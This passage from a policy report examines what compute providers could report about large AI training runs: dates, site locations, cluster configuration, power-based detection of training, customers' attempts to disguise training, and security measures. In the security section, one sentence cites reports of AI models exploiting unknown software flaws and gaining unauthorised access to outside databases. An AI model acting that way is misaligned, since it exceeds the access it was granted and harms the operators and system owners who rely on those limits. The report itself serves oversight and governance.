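| Range if 16-bit | 4.7 to 7.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Estimated: same utilisation, customer's stated format |

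Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate the rate of operations as well as the total. If a customer moves a run from one provider to the next to stay below the threshold, each provider can still see that the run is fast enough that it would cross the threshold if it ran for a normal length of time. The example customer's 20,000 chips have a combined 16-bit peak of 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, which the provider can calculate on the first day of the rental.

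## Dates, location and cluster configuration

A provider could report any of several dates as the start of a training run, including the first day of the rental. Suppose the customer with 20,000 accelerators signs its contract on 1 March. The provider hands over the machines on 1 August, and by 10 August they are running under a heavy, steady load. The developer says training began on 20 August and will take 90 days, so it should end on 18 November. The reservation lasts until the end of the following July.

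### What each date is worth

| Date | Provider's evidence | Grade | When the provider can give it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract signature (1 March) | Signed contract | Observed | Immediately, months before the run |
| Delivery of capacity (1 August) | Handover record, first invoice | Observed; estimated before handover | On the day |
| First heavy use (10 August) | Power and network readings | Observed | Within a day or so |
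| Start of training (20 August) | Developer's statement | Relayed | Only if the developer is accurate |
| Expected end (18 November) | Developer's statement | Relayed | Never, because it is a forecast |

The contract gives the earliest notice of a training run, but it proves only that the customer has bought capacity. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave runs through 2031, long enough for Meta to train many models, and the signing date doesn't show when any of those runs will begin. Some customers make no long commitment. Heim and colleagues explain that providers bill "on-demand" machines in units as short as a second and reserve others for days or months. Only a reservation gives the provider an end date in advance.

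The provider usually knows the planned delivery date better than its customer, because it is installing the machines. Late chips or a late power connection can still delay delivery. Large clusters often arrive in batches, and a developer may start using the first before the rest arrive, so the most useful entry is a list of batches with a date and number of accelerators for each.

A server draws much more power when it is working than when it is idle, so the provider can use power readings to date a cluster's first heavy use closely. Heavy use on 10 August, for example, might have been the provider stress-testing new hardware or the developer doing trial runs, and telling these apart from training takes evidence beyond the power readings. The form would also have to define "first heavy use", for example as the first 24 hours in which the cluster averaged more than half its maximum power.

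Only the developer knows which job it considers the real run. It may abandon a first attempt after two weeks and start again, which leaves two defensible start dates. The end date is harder to predict, because the developer may stop early or decide to train for longer. The provider will see the load fall when training ends, but a fault or a pause would look similar. The reservation has an exact end date, but in this example it falls eight months after training is expected to end, so a provider that reported it as the completion date would mislead the government.

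### Filing before the run, at its start, or both

The January 2024 draft set a deadline of 15 days after a transaction. If the 15 days ran from the signing of the contract, the report in this example would be due on 16 March, five months before training. But because a proposed deal also counted as a transaction, the 15 days might have started when the customer first proposed the deal. The department would have needed to settle this, since negotiations over a large cluster can take months and often fail.

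The September 2024 proposal for developers and cluster owners used fixed dates instead. Its official notice, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), set deadlines of 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October for reports covering the next six months. A developer that had decided by 15 April to start a run on 20 August would have given four months' warning. But one that decided on 16 July and started on 20 July would not have had to report until 15 October, three days before a 90-day run ended.

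Twice-yearly reports are slower still. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, October 2024), a rule for foreign data centers, required approved operators to report their chip inventory, when chips arrived and who received them, and how each customer was using the machines. An operator that received chips on 2 January would first have reported them in July. That is soon enough for checking an inventory but too late for early warning of a three-month run.

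A deadline tied to an event works better for the first report, and governments have to choose the event. A report before the run gives officials time to ask questions while the developer can still change its plans, but several entries will be forecasts and some runs will never happen. A report triggered by the start of the run can give the actual dates of delivery and first heavy use, but if it is due 15 days after the start, a sixth of a 90-day run will be over by the deadline.

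The provider could report both planned and actual dates with little extra work. It would file within 15 days of signing the contract or, under a multi-year contract, within 15 days of learning about a planned run. It would send a short update after the first heavy use and another when the customer released the machines or the load ended. It would label each date "planned" or "actual" so that officials could see which forecasts had been replaced. The provider could draw both updates mainly from billing and power records.

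Officials also need to know whether a run that has not started is late or cancelled. The September 2024 proposal would have addressed this by requiring a company that had reported an activity to either report something new or confirm that it had nothing new to report in each of the next seven quarters. A provider with an open report could likewise send a one-line notice each quarter that the planned dates had not changed.

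### Three meanings of location

A company with its headquarters in Paris can have engineers in London who start a job on accelerators in Virginia. A form that asks for "location" without defining it could get any of the three as an answer.

The location of the chips determines which government can inspect them or order the operator to switch them off. The provider can report the location as an observed fact if its staff installed or maintain the machines. A full street address, which the provider has, is more useful than the name of a cloud "region" such as Northern Virginia. One region can contain many buildings, so its name is not precise enough for an inspection.

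The customer's headquarters indicates which country's laws and officials can put pressure on the developer. It belongs with the identity field, where the provider has to check it against company records. The headquarters location can also determine whether chips bound for a site need a licence under the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, which covers data centers "wherever located".

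Where the customer connects from is the weakest evidence of the three. The provider can see the network address, but a customer can route its traffic through another country, and an engineer may be travelling. The address can still help officials decide whom to question, because the January 2026 chip-export rule makes a remote user's physical location relevant.

The 2024 draft nevertheless asked for this place but not for the site of the chips. The text AGORA reproduces covered any service owned by an American company or operated in the United States, so the chips could have been in Finland or Japan.

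A government can check the reported location of chips against other records if it keeps them. The October 2024 data-center programme approved particular sites, and an operator could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, recommended a chip registry to track large concentrations of hardware. If a provider reported 20,000 accelerators at an address where the registry listed 5,000, officials would know to ask about the other 15,000.

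### A run on linked sites

A developer might train one model on 60,000 accelerators in Ohio and another 60,000 in Iowa, with each accelerator having a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Neither site alone would reach the 10<sup>20</sup> threshold for a large cluster, but together they would exceed it.

Under Executive Order 14110 the owner would not have had to report them, because the order's definition of a cluster required the machines to be in one data center. The September 2024 proposal dropped that requirement. It covered machines "transitively connected" by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, so if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. A single fast link between Ohio and Iowa might therefore have made the two sites one cluster.

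That test is too simple for training. If 60,000 accelerators in each state shared one link of 400 gigabits per second, each would get less than 7 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. At that speed, the usual training methods, in which all the chips exchange results at every step, would be too slow to be practical.

But a slow link rules out only some methods of training a model jointly across sites. The developer could still train a copy of the model at each site and combine the copies occasionally. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which the same link could carry in about 16 seconds. Exchanging weights once an hour would hardly delay the run.

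The November 2026 rule, as Morrison Foerster summarises it, defines "linked data centers" by what the sites do together and sets no link speed. This suits a rule about access to capacity, because it covers an operator that divides a customer's machines among several buildings. But the definition is too broad for a training report, since two data centers that keep copies of the same online shop might meet it even if no customer has ever trained a model across them.

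A provider should list every site it has assigned to the customer, the number of accelerators at each, and the total capacity of the links between them. If a run is split between two sites and one provider operates both, it can observe all of this and measure the traffic between them. If different providers operate the sites, each can see only data leaving for an outside address. Heim and colleagues point out that the amount and timing of this traffic can help show whether outside machines took part in a run. The developer would still have to name the other site, and a shared run number would let officials match the two reports.

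The list matters most when the sites are in different countries. If the second site were in Norway instead of Iowa, a report that named only Ohio would lead US officials to think they could inspect the whole run.

### A landlord who does not operate the servers

The tenant that operates the servers is better placed than its landlord to file a report, but it may need some facts from others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a set of answers about a rule it later rescinded, covers cases in which one company owns the data center, another guards it, and others own the chips, manage digital security or use the computing power. The chip owner was to apply for approval. If it could not certify everything itself, it had to name the other companies, and the Bureau could require written assurances from them.

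Training reports could use the same arrangement. An operator with staff on site can see for itself where the machines are. An operator that manages them remotely may have only a lease and delivery receipts. With written confirmation from the landlord, it could report the location as checked. The landlord could also confirm the power supply. The landlord's meter readings could help date the first heavy use if one customer has the whole hall, but not if the tenant has divided the machines among several customers.

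The landlord might have to do more if a foreign cloud company rented space in Virginia and operated its servers from abroad. The 2024 draft placed its duty on American providers, which included anyone located in the United States but might not have included this company. The landlord would then be the only party that US officials could easily reach, and if it had to name its large tenants, officials would at least know whom to ask.

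### What the configuration reveals

The configuration of a cluster sets a limit on the largest single job it can run.

| Item | What it reveals about the largest job | Provider's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator model and number | The combined peak speed of the chips | Inventory, assignment records |
| Network speed between chips | How many chips can work efficiently on one job | Network plan, switch settings |
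| Number of sites | Whether the job has to cross slower links | Site records, contracts for links |
| Storage | Very little, at least for a text model | Billing records |
| Power | The most chips that can run at once | Meters, supply contract |

The most useful network entry is the size of the largest group of accelerators that can all exchange data at full speed, because the number of chips alone can be misleading. A cluster of 20,000 accelerators on one fast network has the same peak speed and produces the same invoice as five separate groups of 4,000. But in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the single cluster could put about 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations into one model, while a job confined to one of the smaller groups could reach only 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. "Network speed" alone is ambiguous, because the figure might apply to each chip, each server or a link that thousands of chips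 share.

Storage is much less useful, because the amount a developer rents gives little idea of the model's size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each take up about 62 terabytes and would fit in one storage server. Developers rent far more than this to save copies of the model during training and for other work. Video takes up much more room, but a large order for storage could equally be for an archive.

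Power draw is a good check on the reported number of chips. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them need up to 14 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. If a provider reported 5,000 H100s in a hall drawing 14 megawatts, it would need to explain the difference, because those chips would draw at most 3.5 megawatts. The power supply contract also indicates how far the customer could expand without a new power connection.

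A provider that built the cluster knows its location and configuration first-hand, because it ordered the chips, planned the network and needs an accurate inventory to replace faulty parts. Encrypting the customer's work does not hide any of this. The main exceptions are providers that only lease out space and those whose customers install their own equipment. Even a perfect description of the hardware shows only what the customer could do with it. For example, a developer with 20,000 accelerators may train on 16,000 and use the rest for experiments.

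### Why configuration usually goes in the long report

The completion date usually goes in the short report and the cluster configuration in the long one. If fields were assigned by the quality of the evidence, these two would be swapped, because the provider can observe the type and number of accelerators but can only relay the expected completion date.

A better argument for the usual division is that officials need the end date sooner than they need a description of the network. If they want to intervene during a run, they need to know how long they have, and even an unreliable end date helps them plan.

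The division also keeps less information out of the short report than it seems to. The provider needs the number and type of accelerators to estimate operations, so it has already collected them. If it reports 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days, an official can divide by 2,160 hours and get 20,000 accelerators. Even if the provider gives only an estimated total of operations, an official who guesses the chip model can roughly estimate the number of accelerators.

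It therefore makes sense to split the configuration between the two reports. The model and number of accelerators could go in the short report, so that officials could check the estimate of operations. The network plan, storage and power supply are harder to infer from the other fields and could stay in the long report.

### Commercial sensitivity

Developers and providers have good reasons to keep a configuration secret. A rival that learned the size and delivery date of a new cluster could guess when the next model would appear. Other customers could learn how much spare capacity a provider had, which would help them negotiate. An exact address combined with a plan of the power and network connections would help a saboteur.

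In its September 2024 Federal Register proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the information companies would report as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, although companies were to send their first notices by email. The law behind the proposal prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defense. That prohibition does not prevent theft by hackers or leaks by careless officials.

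Governments already receive some of this information. Heim and colleagues cite European rules that require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their power capacity, energy use, data traffic and total data stored. About 700 H100s would reach that threshold. However, these reports cover a whole site and do not link the machines to a particular customer or run, which is the information competitors would most like to have.

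Reporting the number of accelerators as a range weakens the estimate of operations. Suppose the provider reports "16,000 to 32,000 accelerators" instead of 20,000. With utilisation of 30 to 45 per cent, the 90-day total could be from 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, compared with one and a half times when the number is exact, and it now exceeds the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. The range would also fail to conceal the number of accelerators if the same form included exact chip-hours and dates. Ranges are more suitable for a summary that the agency shares with other departments or publishes.

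Broad classes work better for describing the network. The provider could choose between "one fast network", "several fast networks with slower links" and "separate groups", and add the size of the largest group. An official needs little else to judge the largest job the cluster could run, and the provider does not have to reveal the system's detailed design. Heim and colleagues expect each provider to offer only a few configurations suitable for frontier training, so a provider could describe each one to the agency once and cite a code for it in later reports.

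The agency could ask for the full plan only when it had a particular reason. The September 2024 proposal allowed 30 days for answers, which would be a long time in a 90-day run, but a provider with the network plan on file could reasonably send it within a week.

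## Whether the work is training, and what the model is for

A form should ask separately what the machines will do and what the finished model is for, because the provider can check the first answer against its own meters and logs but usually has to take the second on trust. If the form asks only for "intended use", one customer might write "model training", which answers the first question, and another might write "medical research", which answers the second.

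The kind of work also affects how officials read the estimate of operations. If a provider reports all the operations a customer's accelerators performed between two dates, but half of the accelerators were running a finished model for users, the total is a poor guide to the size of any training run.

### How training differs from other work

In each step of a large training run, the accelerators all calculate at once and then exchange their results. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging, so the cluster's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model this cycle with calculation filling 55 to 80 per cent of each step and power dropping by about 30 per cent during the exchange.

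Serving users, which engineers call inference, is less regular than training. Reading a user's prompt takes a short burst of heavy calculation. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips often wait for data from memory. Requests arrive at random, and separate servers handle them independently, so one server's peak often coincides with another's dip. The combined swing in power of 10,000 chips is 10,000 times that of a single chip if they work in step, but only about 100 times if they work independently, because random swings grow with the square root of the number of chips.

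Data-center planners already allow for this difference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centers, which found that training jobs peaked within about 3 per cent of the maximum rated power, while inference left about 21 per cent unused.

Scientific simulation is harder to tell apart from training. Like a training run, a climate model can occupy a large cluster for weeks, and its processors exchange results after every simulated time step. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. The type of arithmetic is a better clue, because many simulations need 64-bit numbers while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones.

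| Signal | Training a large model | Serving users | Scientific simulation | Provider's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Near the maximum, rising and falling in step | Varies with demand | Often high, sometimes with a rhythm | Its own meters |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy, regular exchanges across the cluster | Mostly within small groups | Regular exchanges, often between neighbours | Its own switches |
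| Traffic with the outside | Little once the data has arrived | Constant requests and answers | Little | Its own switches |
| Chip activity | Mostly 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic | Similar arithmetic, with more waiting for memory | Often 64-bit arithmetic | Chip counters, if it can read them |
| Job length | Days to months | Open-ended | Hours to months | Allocation records |

The provider can take all of these readings without opening the customer's files. With bare-metal rental or confidential computing, however, it may have data only from its meters, switches and allocation records.

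Job length is the weakest of the five signals. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training runs that keep thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months. A popular chatbot can occupy its machines for longer, so a 90-day rental could be for either training a model or running one.

### What the classification experiments found

Engineers can train a classifier, a program that recognises the kind of work from such signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites earlier classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using records from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. Accuracy fell when a customer spread the training across several providers.

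The same paper reported in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power alone. A false positive is a job other than training that the method labels as training. A regulator needs this rate because a method that catches every training run is of little use if it also flags every weather-forecasting job.

Three later studies supplied some of the missing evidence. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used counters built into the chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around a single chip's power cables. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power meter of a whole data center.

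| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Readings | Nine counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second | Electric current, 10 million times a second | Power of the whole site, 20 times a second |
| Data | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia models, with up to eight chips at once | 930 five-second recordings on one H200 | Simulated five-minute recordings, 200 of each kind per test |
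| Result | 98.2 per cent accuracy | 97 per cent accuracy | At least 96 per cent of undisguised training detected |
| False positives | 3.06 per cent | Part of the 3 per cent total error | Set at 1 per cent per recording |

Rahman and Tajdari's method would be the cheapest for a provider, because the counters come with every recent Nvidia chip and reading them does not slow the customer's job. Their classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. The comparison jobs included chatbots, image generators, physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier still labelled at least 99 per cent of undisguised jobs correctly on a chip model it had not been trained on.

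Even with a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, most flags can be wrong when training jobs are rare. Suppose a provider classifies one short reading from each of 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training. At the rates in the study, it would flag all or nearly all of the 20 training jobs and about 30 of the others, so three in five flags would be wrong. The provider can avoid most of these errors by checking only customers with enough accelerators for a reportable run.

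A provider can also watch a job for longer. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average, while a provider would have weeks of readings from a large job. More readings help less if the classifier keeps making the same mistake about the same job, as it might with an unusual simulation.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier used only power measurements, and they tested it on language models that were not in its training data. They found that training is easiest to identify when the software updates the weights, which a chip serving users never does. This step depends on the speed of the chip's memory, so the chip briefly draws less power.

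The comparison was easier than the one a cloud company would face. The inference recordings covered only processing prompts, not generating answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's time. The sensor also has to sit beside the chip. Accuracy stayed near 95 per cent when the sensor took about 38,000 readings a second, but an ordinary building meter takes far fewer. A provider could use such sensors for spot checks on a few servers, though probably not on all 20,000 chips of a large cluster.

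Kimpson and colleagues' method needs only one power meter at the entrance to the site that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The software divides five minutes of readings into short overlapping frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for one strong rhythm that persists from frame to frame.

The rhythm drifts because every training step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent of runs with moderate drift. The tracking method detected all of them.

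A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per recording would produce almost three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined evidence from successive recordings and raised an alarm as soon as the running result passed a much stricter limit. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this produced three false alarms.

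These figures only partly fill the gap identified in April, because they don't come from a working data center. Kimpson and colleagues based their simulated inference on published accounts of how serving systems behave, but had no real power traces to compare it with. They also warn that some honest work, such as running a finished model over a large batch of documents, has a similar rhythm. Before relying on the method, a provider would have to measure how often it raises false alarms on its own customers' known jobs.

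### Customers that disguise their work

All three studies also tested cases in which customers or operators tried to disguise training as something else. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguises when it had not been trained on them, and all of them once it had been trained on examples. Gargiulo and Kulp's improved detector caught at least 98 per cent of training under each of the four disguises they tried.

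Disguising a training run makes it less efficient. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues' most effective disguise escaped detection in 13 per cent of simulated runs after a full day, but in a small experiment it needed 93 per cent more computing power to reach the same result. On rented machines, this extra work would appear on the customer's invoice and raise the provider's estimate of operations, so a customer that hid the nature of its work could still draw attention to its size.

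The provider has an advantage over the outside inspector that Kimpson and colleagues had in mind. It knows which racks each customer occupies, so it can meter each customer's power separately instead of looking for one customer's pattern in the power draw of a whole building. This advantage disappears when the provider trains its own model.

### Reinforcement learning looks like both

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts at a task and updating the model's weights. Generating attempts uses the same computation as answering users, so the machines may appear to be serving a finished model for much of the run.

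The balance between generation and training updates depends on whether the provider counts time or operations. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so updates make up three-quarters of the operations if the developer trains once on every token. But generation is slow, so it can still take most of the time. A provider that took a few short readings at random might see mostly generation and wrongly report that the customer was serving users.

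One round of generation and updating can also last many minutes, whereas Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. Their method might still detect the updates if each round contained enough ordinary training steps. Some developers instead have one group of machines generate attempts continuously while another group trains, so most of the cluster runs only inference. Kimpson and colleagues did not test asynchronous training.

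Rahman and Tajdari disguised training runs by mixing them with large amounts of inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs detected 52 to 60 per cent of these runs. After it was trained on other disguises, it detected 87 to 100 per cent. An honest developer using reinforcement learning might produce a similar mixture of training and inference, so officials should not treat this mixture as a sign of concealment.

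Network traffic could help show whether the work is training. A chatbot exchanges messages with thousands of outside users, while most of the text generated for reinforcement learning stays inside the cluster. The machines that generate that text also need the new weights after an update, about 810 gigabytes for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. A provider that saw regular bursts of this size from one group of machines to another would have good reason to suspect training.

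### Reporting the kind of work

The provider can report an estimate of the kind of work only after the work has begun. When the customer with 20,000 accelerators signs its contract in March, the provider has an order for a large cluster and the customer's statement that it will train a model. By September, the provider also has power and network readings. The update it files after the first heavy use could read "probably training" and list the signals it relied on, the dates of the readings and its method's false-positive rate.

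The provider should also be able to choose "mixed" or "unclear". If the only options were training and inference, the provider would have to give a wrong answer for a customer that trains a model on half its machines and serves users on the rest. For that customer, the provider could estimate how many machines do each kind of work, which would also improve its estimate of the operations used for training.

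Providers may differ in how readily they report training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that a job is training, and its user chooses the cut-off above which a job counts as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to choose a low cut-off to miss very little, and a provider to choose a high one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. If each provider chose its own cut-off, one could report a job as "training" that another would report as "unclear". The government should either set the cut-off or ask providers for the probability.

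### Why the purpose comes from the customer

None of these signals shows what a model is for. The chip counters record physical effects such as heat and power draw, not the training data. Rahman and Tajdari think this protects customers' privacy, but it also means that a model trained on legal contracts would look much the same as one trained on weapons manuals if they had the same size and design.

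A provider can check a customer's stated purpose against the customer's public records and existing products. If a group of hospitals orders a cluster for "medical research", those sources make the statement plausible. But they only show what business the customer is in, and the same hospitals could train a model to handle insurance claims.

Often the customer cannot say precisely what the model is for either. Developers build general-purpose models to do many things, and other people choose most of the uses later. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, so no list of uses written before training could have been complete. Even a specialised model can have more than one use. A drug company might train a model to predict which molecules are poisonous so that it can avoid them, and somebody else could use the same model to find a poison.

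"Intended use" can mean what the developer plans to sell, what it will allow others to do, or what the model will be able to do. The January 2024 draft was concerned with whether a model could aid malicious cyber activity, whatever the customer intended. One threshold in Executive Order 14110 depended instead on whether the training data was mainly biological sequences.

Specific questions are better than a blank space marked "purpose". A customer could fill that space with "general AI research", which would be hard to disprove. A form could instead ask whether the training data will include biological sequences, whether the customer plans to release the weights, and whether it is training the model for a military or intelligence body. The provider would still have to relay the customer's answers, but a single contract or data file could later show that a "no" was false.

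### The exemption for recommender systems

Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, whether a licence is required depends on what customers use the machines for. The requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

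A recommender system predicts which products, videos or posts a person will choose and shows the most likely ones first. Companies train these systems on accelerators and then run them for users, as they do with language models. The Bureau is also concerned about computing power that can train or run advanced models. Whether the machines are training or running a model is therefore not enough to determine whether the exemption applies.

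Suppose a data center in Norway rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese online retailer. Their combined capacity is about 15.8 million TPP, above the rule's threshold of 12 million. If the retailer uses all of them for product recommendations, the licence requirement does not apply. But suppose it also trains a general chatbot on some of them, and the exempt work does not count towards the threshold. Using 500 chips for the chatbot would put the retailer below the threshold, at 7.9 million TPP, and using 800 would put it above, at 12.7 million. The retailer could switch from 500 to 800 overnight by changing its software.

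The data center could first check that the retailer has a real shop with enough customers to need so many chips. That would expose a shell company, but it would not be enough for a large technology group. ByteDance, for example, runs video apps that depend on recommendations and also develops large language models, so its clear need for a recommender system does not show what it does with a particular cluster.

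The data center could learn more from network traffic. Requests from a shop should rise when its customers are awake and fall when they sleep. A recommender normally returns a short list in a fraction of a second, while a chatbot sends text over several seconds. The data center could see the size and timing of these messages even if the customer encrypted them. A customer that claimed the exemption but received no requests from shoppers for three months would need to explain what the machines were doing, although it might be training a new recommender.

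The training phase is harder to check. Older recommenders store very large tables of information about people and products, and look up only a few entries for each prediction. This strains memory and the network more than the chips' arithmetic, so the readings should look different from those of a language model. But some companies now build recommenders from the same kind of neural network as language models, which makes the two harder to tell apart. The recent experiments help little with this, because Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only language models and non-AI work, and Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate recommenders separately.

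The data center would need the customer's cooperation to get stronger evidence. The contract could reserve certain machines for the recommender and let an independent auditor inspect the code and a sample of the data. The auditor could also assess borderline products, such as a shopping assistant that uses a language model to recommend goods in conversation. An official might consider this a general language model even if the retailer calls it a recommender, so the data center should ask for a description of the system and not accept the label alone.

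One check at the start of the contract is not enough. As Morrison Foerster explains, the licence requirement can also apply when a permitted use later changes to a restricted one. Because "knowledge" includes conscious disregard, a data center could not safely rely on a signed form that listed the use as "recommender system" if it had ignored months of readings that pointed to something else.

The data center's records should therefore distinguish between what the data center has checked (the retailer's business), what it has observed (the pattern of traffic), and what, without an audit, it has only the customer's word for (that the machines run only a recommender).

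### Recording the customer's statement or leaving it out

The best argument for including a statement of purpose is that it commits the customer to a claim that officials can later check. If a customer states in March that it will use 20,000 accelerators to train a weather-forecasting model, and then releases a chatbot in December, officials can point to the dated statement and ask what happened. Without that statement, the customer could say that it had always planned to build a chatbot and that nobody had asked.

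If the customer says it will run physics simulations but the meters and switches show the usual pattern of AI training, the provider may find the contradiction and report it during the run. This works only for claims about the kind of computation. The readings would not help if the customer said it was training a weather model but trained a chatbot instead.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the customer lied, because its plans may have changed. For example, a company that meant to build a weather-forecasting model may decide that chatbots are more profitable. To keep the record useful, the customer would have to update its statement when its plans changed, and the provider would have to forward the update. Companies may also answer vaguely because they are reluctant to describe unreleased products to a government.

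The main argument for leaving the statement out is that it may look verified. An official who reads "medical research" in a certified report from a large cloud company could easily assume the company had checked it. The word "relayed" beside the entry reduces this risk, but someone copying the entry into a database or a briefing for a minister may leave the word out. The official might then give less attention to the runs with the most reassuring descriptions.

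Where developers have to notify the government themselves, the government should ask them directly what the model is for. Developers know more about their plans than compute providers do, and they would be accountable for any false statement. Asking the provider as well would add little unless officials wanted to check whether the developer had told the provider something different.

The provider has more reason to relay the customer's statement when the developer is abroad and does not have to report to the government. In that case, the customer could sign a separate page, in its own words, answering the questions about data, release of the weights and military work. The provider would attach the page and certify only the date it received the statement and whether it knows of anything that contradicts it. If an agency's database cannot store the answers with the customer's name attached,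 the agency should leave the answers out and ask for the page when it is concerned about a particular run.

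## Security and safety measures

Security and safety are different, although the long report puts them in one field. Security protects a model and its machines from theft and intrusion. Safety concerns what the model might do, such as help someone build a weapon or break into other computers. Theft of a harmless translation model's weights is a security failure but hardly a safety problem. A chatbot that gives a paying user instructions for making a nerve agent has failed on safety, even though nobody has broken in.

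Some events involve both security and safety. A thief who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, so a security failure can undo safety work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If a model did this from inside a provider's data center, the safety failure would also be a security incident for the provider.

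A compute provider knows a lot about security at its own sites and almost nothing about the safety of its customers' models. A form should therefore have separate entries for security and safety.

### Who secures what

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers layer by layer, which they call "shared responsibility". Heim and colleagues describe the usual split. The provider protects the building with locks, guards and cameras. It also updates the firmware (the built-in software that controls a server or chip), disposes of old hardware securely, keeps customers' work separate and runs the firewalls. The customer secures what it puts on the machines, including its code, data and weights. It also decides which employees can use the account and trains them not to give away their passwords.

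How security responsibilities are divided between provider and customer depends on the service. A company that only rents out data center space secures little more than physical access and the power supply, while a provider of virtual machines also secures the hypervisor.

Under the definition of a cloud service in the U.S. Department of Commerce's January 2024 draft, the customer has control over "the operating systems, storage, and any deployed applications". Trained weights are files in storage, so the draft called for providers to describe the protection of something that its own definition puts under the customer's control.

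If an attacker steals a password from one of the developer's engineers and uses it to download the weights, the provider's guards and firewalls can work as intended without stopping the theft, and its logs will record a valid login. The provider might still notice the download, because a large model's weights are very large files and a training cluster normally sends little data out. But developers also copy weights to other sites for ordinary reasons, so the provider would have to ask the developer whether it meant to move the files.

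Heim and colleagues think that many customers could not match a provider's basic security on their own. If provider and customer both follow good practice, they are probably safe from opportunistic attackers. The same measures are "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers, the threat that worries governments most, and attackers have broken into cloud companies before. A provider's truthful statement that it follows industry practice therefore doesn't show that it could withstand a state-backed attack.

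### Grading the items

Most security items involve some facts that the provider knows and others that the developer knows. The provider can observe the facts in the middle column of this table, but it can only relay the developer's claims about those in the last column, unless someone independent has checked them.

| Item | Provider's part | Developer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and access logs | Who entered the data center and when | Security at the developer's offices |
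| Staff vetting | Background checks on the provider's staff | Background checks on the developer's staff |
| Network isolation | Firewalls and separation between customers | Connections that the developer's own software opens |
| Encryption keys | Whether the provider holds a key | How well the developer guards its keys |
| Access to weights | When the provider's staff opened the customer's storage | Which of the developer's staff can copy the weights |
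| Past breaches | Break-ins the provider has detected in its own systems | Break-ins anywhere else |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None | Methods and results |
| Plans to stop a run | How quickly the provider can cut the customer off | What would lead the developer to stop |

Reports should state who can decrypt stored data, which matters more than whether it is encrypted. The answer to whether it is encrypted will almost always be yes, because many providers encrypt stored files by default. If the provider manages the keys, a dishonest employee or an intruder in its systems might be able to read the weights. That risk is smaller if the customer keeps the keys on its own equipment, but the provider then cannot tell whether the customer stores them securely.

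Providers likewise have only some of the information about who can access weights. Heim and colleagues report that providers typically audit their employees' access to customer data, recording who looked, when, and whether they had permission. A provider can use those records to report how many times its employees accessed the data. If the customer manages accounts through the provider's service, the provider may also hold the customer's permission settings, but it doesn't necessarily know which files are weights.

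Dangerous-capability tests are the clearest example of something the provider can report only by relaying what it is told. In these tests, experts or automated systems try to get the model to do something harmful, such as plan a cyberattack or give useful advice about a pathogen. The results depend on the questions, the tools the model has and how hard the testers try. To the provider, a test looks much like any other use of a finished model.

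Even if a customer could use confidential computing to prove that it had run such a test, officials would still need an expert to judge the test's quality, since a model might pass only because the test was easy.

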